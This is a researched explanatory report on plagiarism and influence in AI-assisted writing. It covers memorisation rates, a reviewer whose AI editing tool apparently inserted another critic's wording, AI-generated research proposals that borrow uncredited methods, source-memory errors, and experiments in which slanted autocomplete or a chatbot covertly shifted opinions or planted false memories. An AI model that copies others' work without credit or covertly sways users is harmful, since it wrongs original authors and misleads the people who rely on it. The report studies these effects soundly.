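A match of 50 characters may be a coincidence. Llama 3.1 8B wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which two people could easily write independently. GPT-4o wrote "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f" (the match stops in the middle of a word), and that string appears on only a handful of web pages. Both matches count equally towards the overlap rate.

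Aerni and colleagues asked models to write news articles about real events from before and after each model's training. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. A model can't have memorised reports of events that had not yet happened, so the overlap for later events must come from stock phrases and older articles. This suggests that close to half of the overlap for earlier events comes from having seen the coverage. Some of that half may be shared facts rather than copied wording, since any two reports of the same hurricane will share place names, dates and official titles.

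The measurement also misses some copying. The web sample ends in March 2022, but most of the models' training data extends at least a year beyond that, so a sentence copied from a 2023 article would count as original.

In an explanatory text of 6,000 characters, or about 1,000 words, an overlap rate of 15% means that about 900 characters match something online. They could be 18 scattered strings of 50 characters or a single passage of 150 words. The table shows what would happen if the user ran the text through a similarity checker that flags any run of ten or more identical words. Commercial checkers differ in their settings and the sources they search.

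| What the text contains | Overlap rate | What the checker flags |
|---|---|---|
| 18 stock phrases of about eight words each | 15% | Nothing |
| One passage of 150 words from an online encyclopedia | 15% | The whole passage, with its source |
| The same passage with every sixth word changed | 0% | Nothing |
| The argument of the passage in entirely new words | 0% | Nothing |

If the limit were lowered to eight words, the checker would flag the stock phrases. A text with no copying would then get the same 15% score as one with a copied paragraph, and somebody would have to look at the matches to tell them apart. The checker would still miss the paraphrase. A user who took a score of zero as proof of originality would be wrong in the last two cases.

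### Whether newer models still recite

Nobody seems to have repeated Aerni and colleagues' test on the chatbots of 2025 and 2026. The closest evidence suggests that chatbots rarely recite long passages in ordinary use.

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) studied three models whose training text is public, so they could search that text itself instead of a sample of the web. They prompted the models with sentences that did not occur in the training data and with the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words, 150 to 200 characters in total) of documents that did. The longest passage an output shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens with the ordinary sentences and 25 to 32 with the document openings. At most 0.03% of outputs from the ordinary sentences were at least 50 tokens long and matched a training document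 from start to finish, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% of outputs from the document openings.

The 0.03% is not comparable with Aerni and colleagues' 2.5%, because it leaves out any output that mixes copied and new text. The average length of the longest match in each output is more informative. It was 13 to 18 tokens, or roughly 40 to 70 characters, which is about the minimum length that Aerni and colleagues counted.

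In an odd exception, the models in most cases reproduced at least as much training text when given no prompt, or just one common word, as when continuing a training document. Most of this text was duplicated material, such as licences, code and templates. The models were also base models, which continue a text and are not trained as chatbots, and the prompts were not real users' questions.

Two smaller checks also found little copying. *Mimir* (2026) reports that the developers of a small model gave it 1,000 ordinary prompts in Danish and English and found only two matches of 50 tokens or more between its output and about 141 million training documents. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), researchers had GPT models, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, then looked for runs of 8 and 13 words that the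 generated papers shared with the rest of the originals. The models did not reproduce the originals, even papers from 2019 that they had probably seen in training. The overlap that the researchers did find included a standard citation and a widely reprinted table of statistics. But they compared each generated paper only with its own original and one unrelated paper, so they would have missed a sentence copied from anywhere else.

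Current models therefore seem unlikely to reproduce a page of someone else's prose for a user who didn't ask for it, but it is still unknown how often they reproduce a distinctive line.

### Text fetched during the task

A tool that can search the web can reproduce text that its model hasn't memorised. It retrieves pages and passes them to the model along with the user's request, and the model can then reuse their wording in its answer. The source may be a few months or a few hours old.

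This is probably what happened to the novelist and critic Alex Preston. On 6 January 2026, the New York Times published his review of *Watching Over Her*, a novel by Jean-Baptiste Andrea. In late March, a reader told the paper that the review resembled one the Guardian had published the previous August, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use* (2026). When the Times asked Preston about it, he said he had used an AI tool and failed to catch the Guardian material. On 30 March, the editors added a note to the review explaining this, with a link to the Guardian review, and the paper said he would no longer write for it.

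Preston told TheWrap that he had improperly used an AI editing tool on a draft he had already written. In a statement to the Guardian, quoted in Schaub's *NYT Drops Book Reviewer Who Admits to AI Use*, he said that the AI had "dropped in" language from the other review, and he apologised to its author, Christobel Kent. If that is right, he had asked only for editing. Someone who asks for editing expects to get their own sentences back improved, so they have less reason to check for wording from someone else.

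The claim that the copying was accidental rests largely on Preston's word. According to the editors' note, which Dave Lee reproduces in full in *A clear violation*, Preston also said he had not used AI in his earlier reviews for the Times, and the editors found no issues in those.

It is less certain how the tool got the passages. The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer whose AI tool copied* reports that it took them from the web, but neither the editors' note nor Preston's statements explain how it got them. Memorisation is unlikely because Kent's review appeared less than five months before Preston's, and the model had probably finished training before Kent's was published.

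The Guardian's report on the case compares some of the passages, and FlowingData, a blog about data and charts, reprints them. Kent described a character as "lazy Machiavellian Stefano", and the Times review used the same words with a comma added. Kent called the novel a song of love to a country "battered, war-torn, divided, misguided and miraculous", and the Times review called it a love song to a country "battered, divided, misguided and miraculous". Kent's review in the Guardian described circuses that "spring up on wasteland", while the Times review said they "rise on wasteland".

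Anyone who reads the two side by side can see the copying, but a text-matching program could easily miss it. The longest string shared by the quoted passages is 35 characters, and the longest run of identical words is six, even ignoring punctuation. Aerni and colleagues' measure would give these passages an overlap rate of zero, and the ten-word checker in the table would flag nothing. The tool, or Preston in revising its output, had made small changes that broke up every longer match. A person who had read both reviews noticed the copying almost three months after publication.

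One case can't show how often tools copy from the pages they fetch, and no published study seems to have measured this. Tests of memorisation don't measure it either, because a model can copy a page it has been given without having memorised anything.

### Ideas restated in new words

Research proposals are a good place to look for borrowed ideas because they are supposed to contain new ones, and specialists know what their colleagues have published. In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, experts who were not looking for copying judged AI-generated proposals more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked 13 specialists in language technology to assume that AI-generated research was plagiarised and to search for the sources.

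The specialists examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them with Si and colleagues' program, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four more were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and the other ten were papers by the AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that runs experiments and writes them up. The specialists scored each document from 1 to 5 for similarity to earlier work.

| Score | Meaning | Share of documents |
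|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method corresponds point by point to one or two earlier papers | 18% |
| 4 | Much of the method combines two or three earlier papers | 18% |
| 3 | Some similarity, but no exact correspondence | 32% |
| 2 | Slight similarity | 28% |
| 1 | Completely new | 4% |

Gupta and Pruthi counted documents that scored 4 or 5 as plagiarised, which gave a rate of 36%. They also emailed the researchers whose work appeared to have been copied, and adjusted the scores in light of the replies. Those researchers confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. With so few documents, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 14% to 37% around that second figure.

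Telling people to presume plagiarism invites confirmation bias, because a specialist who expects to find a source may see one in a loose resemblance. The original authors' replies suggest this happened to some extent. By Gupta and Pruthi's figures, authors responded in 18 cases that specialists had first scored 4 or 5, and six of those scores fell to 2 or 3. If the authors who could not be reached had agreed equally often, about 16 documents, or 32%, would have kept a 4 or 5. The authors are not neutral judges, since people may be quick to recognise their own ideas in someone else's work. But the specialists had limited time and may have missed sources, so Gupta and Pruthi consider their figure a lower bound.

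The borrowed ideas may have come from retrieved papers rather than the model's memory. Si and colleagues' program starts by retrieving papers on the topic and uses them to generate ideas, so it can take an idea from one of them, much as Preston's tool apparently took a sentence. The idea then reaches the user with a new name, new wording and no reference to the paper it came from.

The AI Scientist's makers have replied that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions of a kind common among human authors. Researchers do overlook relevant papers, and they sometimes arrive at an existing idea independently. A rate of 24% for AI doesn't by itself show that AI is worse than people, and the reply is quite plausible for documents that scored 3. It is less convincing for those that scored 5, where the whole method matched an earlier one. Two of the AI Scientist's ten papers scored 5 and a third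 scored 4, and the source papers' authors confirmed all three. Also, a researcher who forgets to cite a paper has at least had the chance to read it, while someone using such a tool may never have heard of it.

In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) list inaccurate citations among the common failures of their system, the AI Scientist, and warn that automated paper-writing could reuse other people's ideas without proper credit. The system searches the web and Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and discards ideas that are too close to existing work.

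### How automatic checkers do with borrowed ideas

The documents that scored 5 in Gupta and Pruthi's study had already passed filters of this kind. In Si and colleagues' program, a model searches Semantic Scholar for up to 100 related papers and compares the proposal with each of the ten most similar. It rejects only about 1% of proposals. Of the 40 proposals from that program, nine were confirmed as borrowed. At that rate, for every 100 proposals, the filter would reject one and pass 99, about 22 of them borrowed. Even if the rejected one was always a copy, the filter would catch only about one copy in 23. This is a rough estimate, because the specialists saw only a selection of the proposals.

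To test checkers on a larger scale, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. They used all 480 to test language models, and 36 to test the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin and OpenScholar, a research tool that searches 45 million papers.

| Checker | Copied proposals it caught |
|---|---|
| Turnitin | 0% |
| OpenScholar | 0% |
| Language model that searches for similar papers | 51% to 69% |
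| Language model that receives the source paper | About 89% |

Turnitin's score is unsurprising because the tool looks for matching text, and GPT-4o was instructed to leave none. OpenScholar was not designed to detect plagiarism. The gap between the last two rows suggests that finding the source is a large part of the difficulty. A model given both documents can usually identify that they describe the same method, but it can't compare a proposal with a paper its search didn't find.

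Even the 51% to 69% is probably higher than the models would score on real proposals. Each test proposal came from a single paper, whereas a real one may combine several and add something new. The test also contained only copies, so it didn't measure how often the same models would wrongly flag an original proposal. The models tested were from 2024, and a current one with better search might find more of the sources, although the models that write the proposals have improved as well.

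Deliberate copying shows the same weakness. In Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, a journal editor describes more than 20 submissions that appeared to be AI rewrites of published studies. Their structure, methods and figures closely followed the originals, but their text similarity scores were abnormally low. A genuine paper shares some standard phrases with others in its field, so an unusually low score can be a reason for suspicion. Checking for low scores would not help with an honest user's text, where a borrowed idea may be surrounded by pages of ordinary prose.

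## Why writers mistake an assistant's words and views for their own

A writer who forgets that an idea came from a chatbot won't look for its original author or even mention the chatbot. Psychologists call memory of where an idea or sentence came from "source memory". It can fail while memory of the content stays clear, as when someone retells a joke to the friend they heard it from.

### How people work out where a memory came from

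According to the source monitoring framework, the leading theory of source memory, people infer a memory's source from its features, because memories aren't stored with a label naming where they came from. People who read something tend to remember what the page looked like, where they were and how they felt. If they thought of it themselves, they tend to remember some of the effort, such as the options they rejected. When these details are faint, people rely on rougher cues, such as how familiar an idea feels or how easily it comes to mind.

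These cues can lead people to mistake someone else's idea for a new one of their own, an error called cryptomnesia. As a child, Helen Keller wrote "The Frost King", a story that closely followed Margaret Canby's "The Frost Fairies". Someone had read Canby's story to Keller about four years earlier, and she had apparently forgotten it.

The psychologists Alan Brown and Dana Murphy ran the first experiment on cryptomnesia in 1989. People in a group took turns naming examples of a category, such as kinds of bird. Later, each person tried to recall the examples they had given and to think of others that nobody had mentioned. About 3% to 9% of the time, they gave an example that had come from someone else. Later research found that the error was more common among people who were distracted when they first considered the idea.

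People are also more likely to mistake an idea for their own after working on it. In the 2000s, Louisa-Jayne Stark and Timothy Perfect had groups come up with ideas such as new uses for everyday objects. Thinking of ways to improve someone else's idea afterwards made people much more likely to recall it as their own a week later, while only picturing it had little effect. One explanation, from the source monitoring framework, is that improving an idea leaves much the same memories of mental effort as inventing one.

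People who write with a chatbot often ask it for ideas, pick one and rework it. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) point out that a chatbot's suggestions suit the task, that users can edit them at once, and that they end up in the user's own document, where they look like the rest of the text. The suggestions also read smoothly, and people can mistake ease of reading for a sign that they wrote the text themselves.

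### A memory test for work done with a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues tested this with 184 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant got eight practical problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and suggested five ideas for each one, using one to three keywords per idea. They then wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas. They produced half of the ideas and half of the sentences alone, and the rest with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 mini. When participants worked alone, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting. When they worked with the chatbot, they could only paste in its text and delete parts of it.

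About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than one in ten had guessed beforehand that the study was about memory.

The percentages below are the researchers' estimates for a typical participant. The odds are the number of correct answers for each wrong one.

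| Who had the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Idea's source correct | Odds for the idea | Sentence's source correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 12.2 | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 0.6 | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 1.8 | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 3.8 | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues report their main results as changes in odds, which sound more dramatic than changes in probability. When people had done everything themselves, they named the idea's source correctly 92.4% of the time, or 12.2 times for each mistake. When the AI had the idea and the person wrote it up, they were right only 0.6 times for each mistake. The odds were therefore 95% lower, but the share of correct answers fell by 55 percentage points, to about 37%. When the person had the idea and the AI wrote it up, the odds were 86% lower, but the share of correct answers fell only to 64%.

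Even so, 37.7% is worse than chance. There were only two possible answers, so people must have claimed as their own about 62% of the AI's ideas that they had written up themselves. They also credited the AI with 36% of their own ideas when it had written the sentence. Averaged over both ways of writing up an idea, they claimed roughly four in ten of the AI's ideas and credited it with two in ten of their own.

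One reason may be that participants saw the sentences during the test but not the original keywords. Many seem to have judged the source of the idea by the sentence, and 58% mentioned using style as a clue. Going by the last column of the table, someone who always named the same source for both would get the idea's source right about 90% of the time when the two sources matched, but only about 20% of the time when they differed. Participants actually scored 38% and 64% on mixed work, so they did remember something about the ideas, especially their own.

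The researchers advise keeping the AI's role consistent, and people who had used AI for both steps were more accurate than those with mixed work. But that may be partly because they guessed from the style and happened to be right. They may have remembered the idea itself no better.

Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to separate remembering from guessing. It estimated that people remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences. When they had to guess, they credited themselves 57% of the time for ideas and the AI 60% of the time for sentences. These are rough averages, because the model did not capture all the patterns in the data. They suggest that writers who forget the source will tend to credit the AI with the wording and themselves with the idea. If the chatbot had restated someone else's idea in new words, text-matching software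 would miss the borrowing.

At the end, people overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences, in relative terms. Someone who got 60% of the ideas right would, at the average rate, have guessed 67%. Their confidence in particular answers was also a poor guide to whether they were right. When people had done everything alone, they were about 11 points more confident in correct answers about ideas than in wrong ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. With mixed work, the difference was less than two points.

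Writers may remember more about ideas they care about and have worked on for months, and they can often look up their old chats. The researchers also avoided emotional or opinionated problems, so their results can't show whether people more readily claim an AI's idea when it fits what they already think. The source monitoring framework gives some reason to expect that they do, because such an idea would feel more familiar. If so, confirmation bias would also contribute to accidental plagiarism, but people in this experiment made many mistakes without it.

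### Signing a text that the AI wrote

Writers sometimes put their name to text they know an AI wrote. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people prepare four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. Participants wrote one card themselves, and GPT-3 wrote the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words of one AI-written card, chose another from three versions, and had to accept the last as it was. They then posted each card on a website with a blank field for the author's name.

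People felt that the AI-written cards belonged mostly to the AI, but only six or seven of the 30 named it as an author of any given card. Training the model on a participant's own writing made no detectable difference. Some participants also said that the card they had written alone belonged partly to the AI. Draxler and colleagues suggest that these participants may have reused phrases from the AI's versions or answered carelessly.

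In a second study, 96 people chose the author from a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3", and 71 of them credited the AI. Slightly more, 79, gave credit when they believed a person called Sasha had written the card. The menu may have reminded people that they could name the AI, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to a menu or a blank field. Attitudes may also have changed between the studies, which took place in July and December 2022, before and after ChatGPT's release.

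Those who saw no need to credit the AI often described it as a tool, like a word processor. Others worried that a friend would be offended to learn they hadn't written the postcard themselves. Different rules apply to a postcard than to an essay or a news article. Someone who knowingly signs AI text isn't mistaken about its source, but the habit can lead to that mistake later. A year on, a writer who kept no record has only a document with their own name on it, which strongly suggests that they wrote it.

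### How a slanted assistant changes the writer's opinion

Writing with an assistant can also change what people think. In an experiment led by Maurice Jakesch, more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that suggested text slanted for or against social media. Waldron (2023), in the AIhub article *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. That is unsurprising, since the assistant supplied some of the words, but these people were also significantly more likely to say in a survey that they held the same opinion.

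Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased, according to the AIhub article. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that writing with an assistant "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". To the writer, it feels like expressing their own thoughts with some help.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, published in Science Advances in March 2026. The assistant completed sentences as people typed. In an example from Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, someone answering whether the death penalty should be illegal types "In my view", and the assistant suggests that it should be.

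The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms and voting rights for felons. The assistant leaned liberal on two issues and conservative on the other two. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the researchers had asked participants for their views weeks earlier and found no shift in the control group. The groups are therefore unlikely to have simply disagreed from the start.

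Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most participants were unaware of the assistant's bias, and warning them about it before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift.

The researchers attribute the effect to people writing the slanted view themselves, which earlier psychological research shows can change a person's attitude. In line with this explanation, Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than a set of ready-made arguments did.

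However, Particle.news also reports a shift among people who did not accept the suggested text. If they never wrote the slanted words, writing them can't be the whole explanation. They may have adopted the view while rejecting the wording, or the suggestion may have made them think of considerations they would otherwise have missed. Comparing people who accepted suggestions with people who didn't would not show how much writing the words contributes, because those who accept a suggestion are more likely to have agreed with it already.

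Confirmation bias doesn't explain the shift either. The assistant favoured the same side whatever the writer believed, and people of all political leanings moved towards that side. But confirmation bias could help the new opinion last. Someone who now considers a view their own may word their next question to fit it, and a chatbot that tends to agree with users will supply supporting examples. The experiments did not follow participants long enough to show whether this happens.

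### Memories of things that did not happen

A chatbot can also change what people remember about events. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime. Some of them then answered questions about it, either in a survey or with a chatbot, and five of the questions were misleading. People who talked to a chatbot based on a language model formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the survey. The chatbot misled people in about 36% of their responses, and they still had as many false memories a week later.

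The survey is the more useful comparison because misleading questions can create false memories without any AI. The researchers planted the errors on purpose, but an ordinary chatbot might have a similar effect by accident if it accepted a user's mistaken account of an event and built on it. The experiment did not test this.

People also misremember without anyone trying to mislead them. In the memory test by Zindulka and colleagues, participants claimed to have worked on about 27% of the sentences they had never seen. The figure was 39% for sentences about problems they had worked on and 18% for sentences about new problems. The researchers had even tried to make the sentences about familiar problems easier to reject by putting an invented name in each, such as "AquaClean" kelp for cleaning the oceans.

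### Eight weeks of covert argument

The writing experiments suggest that a slanted assistant could gradually change its users' opinions without their noticing, but the most direct test so far found very little such change. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

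| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The difference may be due to how often people encountered the arguments. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. The average effect is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by its effect on them. If covert argument were as persuasive as an open conversation but only one user in 20 brought up the policy, the average shift would be 21 × 0.05, or about 1 point.

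In the writing experiments, by contrast, everyone received slanted suggestions on the issue they were writing about. A columnist who uses a slanted assistant to write about economic policy every week is in much the same position. The effect could therefore be larger than the 1-point average for the few people who often write or ask about a subject.

Concealment is a less likely explanation for the weak effect, because hiding the aim should help a persuader if it has any effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when it disclosed its intent. The experiment used British policy issues chosen because AI had already proved persuasive on them. *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied conversations about conspiracy theories, reports that participants' belief fell by 9 points when they knew the AI would try to persuade them and by about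 11 in the standard version, a difference small enough to be chance.

Evidence did matter in *Just the Facts*, where the conversations became much less effective when the AI had to persuade people without facts or reasoned counterarguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) similarly attributes AI's advantage over human persuaders to supplying more information faster. Its policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A chatbot that slips an argument into a reply about something else has far less room for evidence, and the user has less reason to pay attention to it.

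People may also put up less resistance in an open debate with an AI than with a person. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in persuading a machine. This could also weaken source memory, since objecting to a claim probably helps people remember that it came from the other side.

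Timing may have added to the gap. The open conversation came at the end of the eight weeks, so people probably remembered its arguments better than remarks from a month earlier. The writing experiments also measured opinions soon after people finished writing, and the half-point shift might shrink over time.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world. Both focus mainly on AI intended to change people's views. People using a writing assistant don't need to be drawn into a debate, because they have already chosen the topic and asked for help with it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic,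 yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. An assistant that completes a half-typed sentence may give the user no such reasons.

The covert chatbot also differed from an ordinary one by always arguing against the user's view, whereas a sycophantic chatbot agrees with it. The 1-point result is therefore a poor guide to how eight weeks of agreement would affect people, particularly their certainty about what they already believe.

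## When copying through an AI tool counts as plagiarism

In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine two researchers who ask a chatbot for help with an essay. The chatbot turns their half-formed argument into a clear paragraph, which they edit lightly and keep because it seems to say just what they meant. They don't know that the paragraph closely follows an obscure 1975 article by Smith, which they have never read and the chatbot doesn't mention. Earp and colleagues ask whether anyone has plagiarised Smith.

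Plagiarism usually gives one person credit they haven't earned and denies another person credit they deserve. It can also mislead readers. If García found an error in Smith's argument in 1978 and Müller corrected it in 1981, readers who don't know that the argument is Smith's are likely to miss both papers.

Earp and colleagues think that how much the researchers are to blame depends on how the tool got the idea. If the researchers uploaded Smith's article themselves and didn't read it properly, they are mostly at fault. If the tool found the article online, as probably happened with the Guardian review in Alex Preston's case, someone could in principle have traced the source. If the idea came from the model's training, it may be impossible to trace.

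### Whether the model used Smith's article

A close match doesn't prove that the model drew on Smith. A model that has learned a great deal about a subject might produce the same idea without having seen the article. Let p₁ be the probability that it produces the idea after training that includes the article, and p₀ the probability after the same training without it. If the article can only make the idea more likely, the share of matching outputs that exist because of the article is

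(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the probability of a match is 3% with Smith's article and 2% without it, only a third of the matches are due to her article. For a better-known paper, the probabilities might be 5% and 0.5%, so 90% of the matches would be due to it. Earp and colleagues make the same point without numbers when they say that someone who wrote a well-known paper in a small field has a stronger complaint than Smith.

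Nobody can currently calculate these probabilities for a commercial chatbot. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, explain that similarity between a model's output and an earlier text is fairly easy to measure but doesn't show that the model relied on that text. Methods that estimate a text's causal influence require too much computation to run on large models, and commercial developers don't disclose their training data. If the match is a coincidence, the researchers have rediscovered Smith's idea and should have known the literature better, but they haven't plagiarised her. The rest of this discussion assumes that the model did draw on her article.

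### Rules that depend on the writer's state of mind

One view is that plagiarism requires some fault on the writer's part. US federal rules take this approach to research misconduct in work supported by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The current version, the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), applies to allegations that institutions receive from 1 January 2026. It defines plagiarism as the "appropriation of another person's ideas, processes, results, or words, without giving appropriate credit".

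That definition doesn't mention intent, but a finding of misconduct requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The conduct must also depart significantly from accepted practice in the field, and the evidence must show that it more likely than not occurred. Honest error does not count as misconduct. The wording in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, was the same in August 2026. The table applies these terms to Smith's article.

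| State of mind | Meaning in the rule | Example with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Aiming to carry out the act | Asking it to reword Smith's article so that nobody will recognise it |
| Knowing | Being aware of the act | Recognising Smith's argument in the answer and leaving out her name |
| Reckless | Indifference to a known risk | Submitting the answer without caring whether it copies anyone |
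| Honest error | Not misconduct | Searching properly for earlier work and missing Smith's article |

Under this rule, the essay could contain plagiarism even though nobody had committed misconduct. The rule also seems to have come from cases where the copier had seen the original. An older working definition from the federal Office of Research Integrity (ORI) gives the example of someone who takes an idea from a grant application or manuscript they were reviewing.

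### When failing to check is reckless

The researchers in the example didn't copy Smith intentionally or knowingly, so the question is whether they were reckless. Resnik and Hosseini (2026) argue in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* that anyone who uses AI output in research without checking it is reckless, because these tools are well known to invent facts and copy text. Their clearest example of plagiarism is a manuscript in which the AI reproduced large parts of a published article without citing it. They think an invented citation can amount to fabricating data in a literature review, but it is not plagiarism, because it takes nothing from anyone.

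Resnik and Hosseini acknowledge that recklessness is hard to prove, and only a few misconduct findings have rested on it alone. Some people may fail to check a chatbot's text because they believe it cites everything it uses, not because they are indifferent. The rule refers to "a known risk" but doesn't specify whether the researcher must know about the risk or whether it is enough that others in the field do.

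Not knowing that AI tools can plagiarise is becoming a weaker excuse. *Ten simple rules for optimal and careful use of generative AI*, a guide for scientists from October 2025, lists plagiarism among the risks. Gupta and Pruthi had already found borrowed methods in 24% of the AI-generated research documents they tested. A researcher who has read either can hardly claim to have been unaware of the risk.

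A poor check is harder to judge than no check. According to Foley's *Research Misconduct*, a law firm's summary of the rule, the draft defined recklessness as acting "without proper caution despite a known risk". The final version replaced this with indifference. Someone who searches sincerely but inadequately has arguably failed to take proper caution, but they aren't indifferent.

Even a good search can miss a source. Suppose 24 of 100 AI-generated proposals borrow someone's idea, and a search tool catches 60% of those, in line with the better checkers in Gupta and Pruthi's tests. It would catch about 14 and miss 10, so roughly one in nine of the 86 proposals that passed would still contain a borrowed idea. Someone who only runs a text-matching program has made an effort to avoid plagiarism, but the program can't detect reworded ideas.

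Northwestern University's *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI-assisted research writing* reports on a commentary that Resnik and Hosseini published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2026. They argue that AI's ability to reword text makes verbatim copying less of a problem, while copied ideas remain hard to detect. They want definitions of misconduct to state that a person can commit it by using generative AI. They also expect researchers to do their own background research and review the AI's output carefully.

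Background research is the more important of these in Smith's case, because careful reading wouldn't reveal a source the reader has never heard of. The new definition would make clear that users are responsible for what they submit, but it wouldn't settle how long they have to search. Confirmation bias could also lead researchers who hope their idea is new to accept the first empty search result as proof that it is. That looks more like carelessness than indifference, so the federal rule might not cover it.

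### Whether good faith is an excuse

Another view is that good faith makes no difference, because Smith loses the same credit whether or not the researchers meant to copy her. Earp and colleagues write that most scholarly codes of conduct treat plagiarism as misconduct regardless of intent. The federal rule allows this, since it doesn't limit how universities handle conduct outside its definition. A university with a stricter code could therefore discipline a researcher for an honest mistake that the government would not treat as misconduct.

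Some rules fall in between. One is the plagiarism policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, which the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems quotes in an essay on its website. The policy's examples of plagiarism include verbatim and near-verbatim copying, with no mention of intent, but paraphrasing counts only if it is intentional. The distinction makes some sense, because a long verbatim match is unlikely to be a coincidence, while two people can easily express the same thought in similar terms. Read literally, the policy would cover a passage that a chatbot had copied word for word without the user's knowledge, but probably not the reworded version of Smith's argument.

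A strict rule removes the need to prove what the writer was thinking and gives writers a reason to check more carefully. The main objection is that it punishes people for something they couldn't have avoided. Wührl and colleagues say that users who want to avoid plagiarism currently can't, because chatbots don't identify the sources of material they have memorised. That is slightly too strong, since users can sometimes find the source by searching independently, but no search can guarantee that a paragraph is free of borrowed ideas.

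Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate correcting the record from punishing the writer. Once someone points out Smith's article, the researchers should credit her, even if they copied it innocently. Whether they deserve a penalty depends on what they knew and how they checked. A strict rule is much easier to defend if it only requires a correction than if it can get someone fired.

### Blaming the tool

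If the researchers acted in good faith, perhaps the chatbot is the plagiarist. In *Automated plagiarism*, Martin (2026) compares the user to a politician who reads out a speech without knowing that the speechwriter stole it. He distinguishes ordinary plagiarism, in which people compete for credit, from "institutionalised" plagiarism, in which powerful people such as politicians and celebrities routinely take credit for their subordinates' work and few people object. He uses "automated plagiarism" to mean a model's use of other people's work without adequate acknowledgement. On this account, a student who hands in a chatbot's essay without acknowledging it is copying from a source that was itself plagiarised.

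Martin accepts that a model has no intentions and gains nothing from the credit. He calls it a plagiarist because its output resembles what human plagiarists produce, and he draws on a school of sociology that treats technologies as participants in social networks. This usefully describes where the copying happens, but it doesn't identify anyone who can apologise or accept a penalty.

Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, uses the same term for misattribution that is built into how models generate text and doesn't depend on a researcher's intent. He describes how it can happen without anyone making a false claim. A model produces a result and, when the user asks, reports that a search didn't find it. The user concludes that the result is new and publishes it.

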